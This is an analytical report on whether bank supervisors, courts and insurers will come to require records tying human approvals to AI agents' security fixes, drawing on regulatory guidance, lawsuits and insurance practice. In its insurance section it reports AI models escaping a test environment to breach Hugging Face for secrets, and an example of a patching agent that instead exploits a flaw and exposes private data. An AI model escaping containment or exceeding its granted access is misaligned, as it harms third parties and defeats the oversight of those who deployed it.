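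In October 2026, Reuters reported that three US regulators were asking banks about AI agents in cyber defence: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The agencies ask whether agents identify, prioritise and respond to threats, what limits the agents work under, how the bank monitors and approves their actions, and whether the bank can track and audit their decisions. They also ask what stops an agent from exceeding its authority and whether people remain involved in key decisions. The agencies have put these questions to large, mid-size and smaller banks, in writing and in conversation.

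A bank with an oversight record could use it to answer nearly all of them. But the report relies on unnamed sources, and the three agencies declined to comment. The sources stressed that the regulators were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

An earlier Reuters report, carried by The Standard, described similar questions in routine examinations, including who has the authority to intervene when an AI system goes wrong. One source said AI now comes up in every bank examination. The agencies were relying on existing rules about models, suppliers and consumer protection, partly because new guidance might be out of date by the time it appeared. The OCC had also announced in April that the three agencies planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, which could lead to rules but wouldn't itself create any.

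One of those existing frameworks, US agencies' guidance on "model risk" (the danger of relying on a faulty mathematical model), no longer applies to AI agents. ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026) reports a May speech in which Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the agencies had recently amended this guidance to make clear that it doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. She added that they should assess whether their supervisory guidance is fit for the future. For now, an examiner who wants to see a record of an agent's patches needs another basis for the request, such as the rules on information security.

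*Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an April bulletin from Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, suggests measures that banks and insurers "can consider": establishing clear accountability for AI, limiting what it may do on its own, and maintaining "appropriate human oversight for high-impact decisions". The bulletin builds on B-13, OSFI's existing guideline on technology and cyber risk, which sets a firmer expectation. Under B-13, institutions should approve changes to their technology and be able to trace both the change record and the code through every phase. Of all the texts from financial supervisors, B-13 comes closest to requiring a link between an approval and an exact patch.

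The same bulletin recommends testing and installing patches faster and streamlining change management. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary of a joint statement of 15 May 2026, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury told firms to fix vulnerabilities more quickly and at scale, with automation where appropriate, while mitigating the operational risks. The summary does not mention approval records. According to the Reuters report in October, UK authorities intend to work with the industry rather than add requirements. In the eurozone, the European Central Bank gave banks until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled attacks. One source said that supervisors were also asking banks to map their use of AI and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them.

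The most specific international text on approvals comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and published its final practices for AI adoption on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. An agent that a manager approved in March may be able to do much more by June, which is a good reason to put an expiry date on any standing authorisation.

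The FSB has no power to impose these practices. The consultation version of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that the FSB's decisions create no legal rights or obligations. Orrick (2026) adds that the FSB didn't write the draft practices to deal with risks from frontier models, although some would help.

### Cyber agencies' guidance

National cyber agencies have concentrated on the early steps, from finding a flaw to confirming it. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, advises organisations to give a vulnerability-finding agent only the permissions it needs, ideally in a test environment and under its own service account. It recommends having people guide and validate the findings. A separate service account would also have shown who made the doubtful deployment of 21 November.

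Britain's NCSC warns that finding more flaws can make security worse without a process for managing them. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the agency recommends both AI and human review of results. Other government guidance covers agents in general. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, this guidance calls for organisations to keep an agent's behaviour visible and to have ways of checking it before they rely on the agent in live operations.

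This advice would produce a validated finding and a visible agent, but not a record of who authorised the fix. The table compares the advice with the other texts.

| Text | Force | Log | Human decision | Record linking the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Binding from 2027 or 2028, for high-risk systems | Yes | People must be able to oversee and intervene | Only for remote biometric identification |
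| DORA and Regulation 2024/1774 | Binding on EU financial firms | Yes | Approval of changes, possibly as a class | Not explicitly |
| NIS2 and Regulation 2024/2690 | Binding, with the detail limited to some digital firms | Yes, for those firms | A justified decision not to install a patch | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding; reporting now, most other duties from December 2027 | Documented vulnerabilities | No | No |
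| Product Liability Directive | Binding through national law | No, but courts can order disclosure | No | No |
| US examiners' questions | Informal | How does the bank track and audit agents? | How does it approve their actions? | No stated format |
| OSFI's B-13 and bulletin | Supervisory expectation and suggestions | Traceable change records | Approval of changes; oversight of high-impact decisions | Partly |
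| UK joint statement | Supervisory expectation | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| FSB practices | Guidance | Monitoring and auditability | Approval when a trigger applies | No |
| Cyber agencies' advice | Guidance | Visibility of agents' behaviour | People validate findings | No |

### Will supervisors require the record before a law does?

Rules on change control already apply to fixes that agents write, and examiners have begun to ask how banks approve and track what agents do. Banks tend to treat an examiner's question as a requirement, because they expect to be asked it again at the next examination. If all this is true, large banks will have to keep something like an oversight record even though no statute mentions one.

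The claim about change control is the safest, at least in finance. DORA covers "all changes", and B-13 applies to changes generally. Security guidelines dating from 2001 require US banks to consider separation of duties and controls on changes to systems that hold customer information. None of these rules has an exception for code written by a machine. But they support a weaker conclusion than the argument needs, because a vague ticket with Adler's name on it would probably satisfy most of them, as well as NIST's control CM-3. Outside finance and the other regulated sectors, many companies have no legal duty to control changes.

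The evidence that examiners are asking about this is decent but limited. Two Reuters reports several months apart describe similar questions, which suggests lasting interest, but both are about banks and rely on anonymous sources. Neither report describes an answer that satisfied an examiner, or a bank that faced consequences for a poor answer. US banks generally can't publish what examiners tell them, so a firm expectation could exist for a year before outsiders had good evidence of it.

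It is harder to judge whether companies treat such questions as requirements. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advises financial institutions to consider comparing their governance with the FSB's practices because these are likely to influence supervisors, even though they create no new standard. Skadden is a law firm with an interest in giving that advice, but clients pay for it. GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial markets, replied to the FSB's consultation in July and welcomed the FSB's work towards a consistent approach across countries. The reply shows that the industry follows this work, but not that banks treat the practices as requirements.

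The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a good precedent. It requires the management of US-listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. It doesn't mention change tickets, but companies keep them because auditors sample changes to accounting systems and ask who approved each one. An auditor could include agent-written patches in next year's sample without any new law.

Personal liability gives executives more reason to address these questions. In 2023 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. The regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed a key supplier properly. An executive who knows of the case will probably want evidence of the steps she took before an AI agent changed the payment system.

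In the US, though, supervisory guidance doesn't have the force of law under rules that the banking agencies adopted in 2021, and examiners aren't supposed to criticise a bank for "violating" it. They can still criticise unsafe practices. That could include a bank being unable to explain why an agent had changed its payment system, but a plain change ticket might be enough to avoid the criticism.

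The most serious objection is that supervisors also want speed. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff at the Bank for International Settlements, calls quick adoption of frontier AI essential for reviewing code and fixing vulnerabilities. It reports almost 20 new critical vulnerabilities a day since 1 April 2026, up from ten a day between 2022 and 2025, although the growth of the software industry explains some of the rise. It also cites a June statement in which the cyber agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged leaders to speed up patching. A supervisor who demanded a named approver for every fix would work against that advice and against OSFI's suggestion to streamline change management.

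But streamlining conflicts mostly with slow approvals. Records are less of a problem because software can fill in much of a record without delaying a patch. The FSB's approval triggers also fit well with standing authorisation for routine fixes. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reads the June draft as accepting that people can't continuously monitor agents at scale, which also makes a requirement to approve every patch individually unlikely.

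So the argument supports a fairly modest record. A large bank should expect an examiner to pick, say, 25 fixes that an agent installed last quarter and ask which rule or person allowed each one, and it should be able to answer within days. There isn't yet evidence that anyone will ask what Adler saw on her screen or require a second log outside the agent's control. On this evidence, a software company or a retailer has little reason to expect such a visit. A published enforcement case over an agent's unapproved change would make the argument much stronger, as would a question about approval records in the US agencies' planned request for information.

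### When the record becomes evidence

Suppose a thief finds the flaw on cluster C on Wednesday and takes 400 refunds of £20 each, a total of £8,000. In the dispute that follows, the scanner's entry shows that the shop knew about the flaw on Monday at 09:12, and Hale's entry shows that he chose to leave it open. English courts can require the shop to disclose both entries, because the usual disclosure duty covers documents that harm a party's own case. Hale's entry also shows that he cut the refund limit from £200 to £20, gave a reason and set a deadline. At the old limit, the same 400 refunds could have cost £80,000.

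If Hale had never written his entry, the scanner's finding would still be evidence that the shop knew about the flaw, but the shop couldn't show that anyone had considered it. The main legal danger of AI scanning is that the tools produce evidence of knowledge automatically and in bulk, while evidence of care depends on people making decisions and writing them down. Whether a finding that nobody has read counts as a company's knowledge will depend on the country and the claim, but opposing lawyers will argue that it does.

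The US case against SolarWinds shows how a company's internal security records can be used against it. Hackers hid malicious code in updates to the company's network software, which thousands of customers installed in 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors. The SEC contrasted a security statement on the company's website with internal messages and presentations, including a 2020 document in which staff admitted that engineers couldn't keep up with incoming security issues. Many companies that use AI scanners could now make the same admission in their own records.

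In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims over the website statement continue. The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025, before any trial. They depended on the gap between the company's public statement and its candid notes. Security officers could reasonably conclude that such notes are dangerous, but the same notes would have done much less damage if the company had claimed less on its website. A company that promises customers that "a person authorises every AI-written fix" creates a similar gap if its logs show 40 deployments and 38 grants.

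Recording a breach as a bug report, or an unapproved fix as an approved one, can turn a security failure into a criminal matter. In 2016 Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, learned that hackers had taken data on millions of users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. The false agreements were part of the evidence against him.

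Companies sometimes involve lawyers to keep such documents out of court, but this works poorly for routine records. After Capital One's data breach in 2019, a US court ordered the bank to hand over an outside investigator's report, even though a law firm had overseen the work, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons. An approval record that a company keeps every day is even harder to present as legal advice.

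The company can use the record in court more easily because it is made routinely. US federal courts usually exclude written statements by people who aren't testifying, but they make an exception for records that a business routinely makes at or near the time of an event, unless the other side shows that they're untrustworthy. Adler's approval at 12:40, with her reasons, fits that exception well, unlike an account that the shop's lawyers put together after the theft. The rules also let a qualified person certify that a digital copy is genuine, typically by comparing hashes, so the company doesn't have to bring a technician to court.

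Under another US rule, a claimant generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. The rule exists so that companies don't leave hazards in place for fear of seeming to admit fault. It wouldn't cover Monday's finding or Hale's decision, because both came before the theft.

Companies that want to keep fewer records can usually delete old logs lawfully on a regular schedule, but a US company has to stop once it expects a lawsuit. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company. Running the scanner less often avoids that problem but leaves flaws for attackers to find.

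Adler's interests may also differ from her employer's. If she approved the patch relying on an agent's summary that left out the failed test, the saved copy of the page helps her and hurts her employer, which chose the agent and designed the page. Her employer holds the only copy, so an engineer who might have to defend an approval years later, perhaps after leaving the company, should ask in advance whether she will still have access to it.

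## What insurers ask for and how they could require a record

If a thief takes £8,000 in refunds through cluster C, the shop may try to recover the money from its insurer. Cyber insurance typically covers ransoms, sales lost while systems are down, investigations and legal costs. Other policies cover theft or injury. Before an insurer sells any of these policies, an underwriter decides whether to insure the customer, on what terms and at what price. Underwriters could therefore ask for an oversight record years before any law requires one.

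### How an insurer can impose a practice

An insurer's simplest tool is a question on the application form, such as whether a person approves an AI agent's changes to live systems. The insurer might then give a discount to customers who say yes, or set a higher excess (the first part of each loss, which the customer pays) for those who say no.

A policy condition is stricter, because the customer must keep up the practice while the policy runs or risk losing a claim. An exclusion removes a type of loss from the cover.

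Some insurers already use such terms for unpatched software. Canadian Underwriter's *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (2025) describes clauses under which an insurer denies a claim if the customer left a vulnerability with a severity score of 8 unpatched for 30 days. A 2022 product sheet from the insurer Chubb describes a less strict version, which gives customers 45 days to patch a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. After that, they bear a share of any loss that increases at 46, 90, 180 and 365 days.

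These clauses depend on when the customer installed the patch, not who approved it. After a claim, the customer would need its deployment log and recheck to prove the date, so insurers already have a reason to want those parts of the oversight record. Chubb's clause probably wouldn't apply to the refund flaw, because flaws in a company's private code don't normally get a CVE number.

Few policies contain such exclusions, and brokers have resisted them, according to Coalition's *Taking responsibility in the age of non stop CVEs*. Coalition sells insurance without these exclusions and competes with insurers that use them.

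In much of the US, an insurer may also rescind a policy, treating it as if it had never existed, if an answer was untrue and important to the decision to offer cover. Under England's Insurance Act 2015, if the mistake was careless rather than deliberate or reckless, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done with the right answer. For example, an insurer that charged £6,000 but would have charged £8,000 can pay 75% of the claim.

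Under the same Act, when a condition is meant to prevent a particular kind of loss, an insurer can't rely on a breach that could not have made the actual loss more likely. A missing approval for one patch therefore wouldn't defeat a claim over a stolen laptop.

### What insurers ask about AI

Insurers are known to ask how companies govern AI, but no published application form or policy wording seems to require a record of each authorised fix. Such a requirement would mean asking for proof that, for example, Ruth Adler approved patch d902, which is much harder than asking about governance.

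The best evidence of what insurers ask for is an application form from Philadelphia Indemnity, an American insurer. The company asks applicants what share of their revenue comes from AI software or services and whether they use generative AI to produce original content, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. The form doesn't meaningfully define AI, although a customer who answers wrongly could lose a claim or the whole policy.

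Other insurers ask for more. A consultant at the security firm Tevora says that insurers now ask about rules for using AI, inventories of AI systems and procedures for evaluating their risks (Hinton, 2026, *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions*). Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, tests a customer's models for weaknesses and checks the customer's risk management against international standards, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). But in late 2025 an anonymous security chief reported filling in a 2026 application that had no questions about AI, on Gartner's forum page *How is AI implementation impacting your organization's cyber insurance premium or coverage*. The form may have changed since.

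Much of the writing about insurers' "requirements" is advice. *When AI Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, suggests that insurers should ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system's directives. IT Brew's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (2025) lists human oversight first among recommended controls. *AI Insurance Readiness* (O'Connor, 2026) describes six controls that insurers "require", but O'Connor runs a consultancy, and this description of the market is weaker evidence than an insurer's form or policy would be.

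The closest thing to a published insurance standard for agents comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines a standard, audits and insurance (Fortune, 2025). AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. Under the company's AIUC-1 standard, the evidence would include the settings that restrict the agent's tools, any transaction limits and records of tool calls. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a "supplemental control".

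AIUC treats logs in a similar way. *Log model activity*, myctrl.tools' copy of the standard's logging control, lists activity logs as mandatory and tamper-evident logs as supplemental. Typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging settings, which can show that the shop keeps a log but not that a person authorised the fixes in it. The control comes up for review once a year.

AIUC would like companies to record more than its standard requires. It asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage "auditable execution records" that include tool calls with their parameters, the permissions used, and human approvals, overrides and exceptions. Those fields cover much of the oversight record.

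*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists further questions an underwriter might ask, such as whether the agent recommends actions or executes them, and how it hands work to people. Ideally the answers would include how often people override the agent. The override rate would be hard to interpret on its own, like Claude Code's 97% approval rate.

| Who asks or advises | What they want | Type of evidence | Does it cover each fix? |
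|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Indemnity | AI revenue, use of generative AI for content | Application form, as quoted by Law360 | No |
| Insurers that Tevora sees | Usage rules, inventories, risk evaluation | A consultant's account in Hinton | No |
| Armilla | Model tests, a sound risk framework | Report in Newsmax | No |
| Chubb | Patches within 45 days | Product sheet | The date only |
| AIUC | Activity logs, with human approval optional | Standard and consultation response | Only if the customer chooses that control |

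### Which policy covers an agent's mistake

Insurers treat AI differently in different kinds of policy. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording for much of the US market. In January 2026 it released exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover injury to other people and damage to their property. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

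Insurers took up these exclusions quickly. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that 2,369 exclusion records were in force across 49 states by mid-2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. These figures overstate how many customers have lost cover, because an insurer can file an exclusion without adding it to anyone's policy. Phillips (2026) makes the same point in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* about the more than 60 insurance groups that have filed AI exclusions.

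The exclusions make little difference to the refund shop, because a general liability policy wouldn't normally cover stolen refunds anyway. They could matter a great deal to the maker of a hospital infusion pump if an agent's patch stops the pump and injures a patient.

Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mostly chosen to cover security failures caused by AI. Several have added endorsements (policy amendments) stating that such a failure still counts as a security failure. The limits can be low, however. In an example from Infosecurity Magazine, a company with $5 million of cover could have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

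In August 2026, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording. Most of this work clarifies how existing terms apply to AI. QBE says losses remain covered if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and Beazley says customers want AI risks included in their broad cyber policies. Some in the industry are discussing narrower exclusions, including one for the failure of a single AI platform that affects many customers at once.

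The review followed several cases in which agents broke out of test environments and attacked companies. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with some safeguards lowered. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the models exploited a flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get secret information that would help them in the test.

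For Hugging Face, this looks like an ordinary break-in. Somebody else's software entered its systems without permission, so a cyber policy should cover it unless the policy's definition of an attacker requires a human. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, OpenAI would have a different kind of insurance claim.

Insurers face a harder case when a loss involves valid credentials and no intruder, as at PocketOS. Reuters gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix vulnerabilities. The agent instead exploits one, moves through the network and exposes private data. Many cyber policies pay only after unauthorised access or a similar security event, but in this example the company gave the agent access.

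Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* advises companies to log an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, as well as human approvals, because coverage will depend on the facts. Logs showing that the agent acted outside all its permissions would support the policyholder's argument that its access was unauthorised. But if they show that Adler approved the exact patch that caused the damage, the insurer could use them to argue that nothing unauthorised happened.

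The shop might then need other cover. Some cyber policies pay for accidental system failures, and policies for professional errors may cover harm to clients. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specialised cover for faulty AI output. Insurance Journal (2026) describes a product from the insurer Corgi that adds AI cover to a technology company's errors-and-omissions policy. A company whose agents patch live systems should ask its broker which policy, if any, would pay for a bad patch that a person had approved.

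### How multi-factor authentication became a condition of cover

Insurers have imposed a security practice before: multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Companies could once easily buy cyber insurance without MFA.

That changed after a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write that a spike in claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led to large premium increases. Many attackers had got in with stolen passwords. In May 2021, criminals used a stolen password to enter the network of Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, through an old remote-access account that had no MFA. The company shut its pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

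During 2021, roughly two years after claims surged, many insurers began to refuse new policies or renewals to companies without MFA, at least for remote access and administrator accounts. Insurers could demand this because they were raising prices and cutting limits, which left customers with few alternatives. It also helped that companies could buy MFA off the shelf and that it directly blocks someone who has only a password.

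An insurer that believes an answer on an application was wrong may sue to rescind the policy, as Travelers did in July 2022 against International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. When the company applied for a cyber policy earlier that year, its chief executive signed a statement that it used MFA for remote and administrator access. After a ransomware attack in May, Travelers alleged that its investigation had found MFA protecting only the firewall, not the servers that the attackers reached. The two sides agreed to rescind the policy in August, so no court decided whether the statement was false or an honest misunderstanding.

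The owner of the refund shop could make a similar mistake by signing a form with the statement "a person authorises every AI-written fix". Even if she signed in good faith, her insurer might dispute the whole policy after a loss from a fix that no grant covered. She would be safer attaching a precise description of the rule, including any standing authorisation, to the form.

### Have insurers made companies more secure?

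Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* says insurers' worries about cyberattacks helped make MFA standard. Scholars who study the wider market are more doubtful that insurers improve security.

Schwarcz and Wolff recount that the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts in 2012 to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would use claims to find out which security controls work, then reward customers for using them. The market grew, but most insurers still base prices largely on a customer's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security may pay the same premium as before. Insurers also rely on questionnaires, so they can't tell whether a customer forgot to turn on multi-factor authentication for a few old accounts.

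Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) studied policies and pricing rules that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Many insurers started from a base price tied to the customer's size, then adjusted it, sometimes for security and sometimes for cruder factors. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore (2020) identified market pressures that limit insurers' influence on security. At the University of Kent, Nurse and a co-author compared application forms with three security standards and found that the forms had little on procedures and governance, the areas where an approval record belongs.

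Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers are much less effective as private regulators than many scholars had assumed. One difficulty here is that an insurer that spends heavily to learn whether approval records reduce losses can't stop its rivals from using the answer.

Insurers may also avoid collecting detailed incident reports, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, because plaintiffs could obtain the reports and use them against the policyholder. The same worry could make an insurer hesitate to ask for a file listing every flaw that a customer knew about and left open.

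This evidence suggests that insurers impose a control when a particular kind of loss becomes costly, as they did with MFA, and that they are much worse at finding and rewarding good practice when losses are lower.

### Will underwriters require the record first?

The argument that they will depends on four premises:

- Bad fixes by agents cause losses that show up in insurance claims.
- Companies that keep an oversight record have fewer or smaller losses.
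- Insurers can check cheaply whether a company keeps one.
- Insurers can insist on it without losing too many customers.

Multi-factor authentication met all four reasonably well in 2021. If the oversight record also meets them, an insurer could add it to next year's application form, while a law might take several years.

The losses are not yet easy to see. Reuters notes that the recent incidents caused no reported damage and that insurers have little claims data for losses caused by AI. Claims also won't list a missing approval as the cause. If a bad patch takes down the refund service, the insurer will probably record a software failure and may never ask who authorised the patch.

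A study by Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriting evidence to insurers, supports the case for new controls. Hinton reports that she examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them. In her view, controls such as MFA and patching can't establish that an AI system's decision was "within authority". A grant is meant to establish this. But public databases favour dramatic incidents, and her set covers AI harms of all kinds, including invented legal citations, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent's patch causes an insured loss.

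It is even less clear that keeping the record predicts smaller losses. MFA stops someone who has only a password even if nobody is paying attention, but an approval prevents a bad fix only if the approver notices the problem. In Anthropic's test, only 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command.

Two companies might each lose £50,000 a year to bad fixes if nobody reviewed them. Reviewers at one prevent half of those losses, saving £25,000, while reviewers at the other prevent 13.6%, saving £6,800. If an insurer asks whether a person approves each fix, both companies can truthfully tick "yes", and both would get the same discount. The insurer would do better to ask what share of deliberately planted errors the reviewers catch, but few companies are likely to have that figure.

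Insurers only need to know that customers with a control claim less, not that the control causes lower losses. Companies that keep careful approval records are probably better run in other ways, so the record could help predict claims even if the approvals themselves do little to prevent losses. Its predictive value would fall once insurers required the record, because badly run companies would buy a tool that produces the same entries.

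An insurer would need a lot of data to tell whether companies that keep the record make fewer claims. Suppose 2% of companies without the record claim for a bad fix each year, and only 1% of those with it do. The insurer would need a year of data from about 2,300 companies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the record reduced claims by only 13.6%, it would need about 39,000 of each. Collecting data over several years would help less than usual, because customers will have changed their AI agents by then.

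The cost of checking the record would depend on what the insurer wants to know. A scan from outside can find some unpatched servers but not approvals. If an assessor needs a day to trace 25 fixes and charges £1,000, the fee would be negligible for a bank but substantial for a small firm with a £5,000 premium. The assessor would also need a deployment log outside the agent's control to find fixes that the agent never recorded.

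An insurer can avoid nearly all of that cost by asking for a signed statement and investigating only after a claim, as Travelers did. A requirement would probably first take this form, but a customer with an incomplete record might not find out until after a loss.

Insurers' ability to require a record depends heavily on the market. Conditions favoured them in 2021, but by the last quarter of 2025 average US cyber premiums were falling by 3.3%. HeroDevs' *Cyber insurance and end of life software*, a vendor's blog, attributes that figure to a brokers' association. In such a market, an underwriter who demands a record of every fix may lose the customer to a competitor. Brokers have resisted exclusions for unpatched software, even though patching dates are much easier to document than approvals, so they may also resist a requirement to record approvals.

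Insurers worried about AI can also limit their losses through exclusions or low coverage limits, without asking customers to improve. CSIS describes this as regulating "by withdrawal". These measures protect the insurer immediately and require no expertise in patching. They are particularly attractive for failures that affect many customers at once. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the broker Aon who said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error. If thousands of companies' agents install the same bad fix at once, having a named approver at each company does little to limit the insurer's losses.

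Some people expect insurers to make oversight part of underwriting. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* predicts that cover and premiums may increasingly depend on permission controls, thresholds for human approval, and audit trails. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, compare the opportunity with fire insurance, which rewarded safer building. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC and Trout consults for it, so all three have a stake in the prediction.

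Insurers would more plausibly require individual approval for fixes above a risk threshold than for every fix. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes tying cover to controls that an insurer can audit, and using human oversight only where it reduces expected losses or the risk of very large ones. An insurer following that approach might want a named approver for a patch to the payment system but accept standing authorisation for a library update on a test server.

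On present evidence, the argument better supports the weaker forecast that more insurers will ask whether a person must approve an agent's riskiest actions, and will hold customers to their answers. It does not establish that insurers will soon require a record of each authorised fix. A run of expensive claims could quickly change what insurers require, as ransomware claims did.

### What would show the forecast coming true

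Some of the evidence would be public:

- A large insurer's application form asks whether a person authorises an agent's changes before deployment, and which system keeps the record.
- A policy or endorsement makes such a record a condition of cover, or reduces the payment when a grant is missing.
- An insurer's pricing rules, which many US states require it to file, include a discount for approval records.
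- AIUC moves human approval or tamper-evident logs from its supplemental controls to its core ones.
- An insurer goes to court to rescind a policy because a customer wrongly stated that people approved its agents' changes.

A question on one start-up's form would be weak evidence, because a specialist insurer can be selective about whom it covers. The same question from several large cyber insurers would be much stronger evidence, especially if they refused to quote for applicants who answered "no". The most convincing evidence would be a claims study showing that companies with approval records lost less than similar companies without them. The forecast will have been wrong if agents become common and cause costly claims, but insurers still ask only for inventories and usage rules at renewal.
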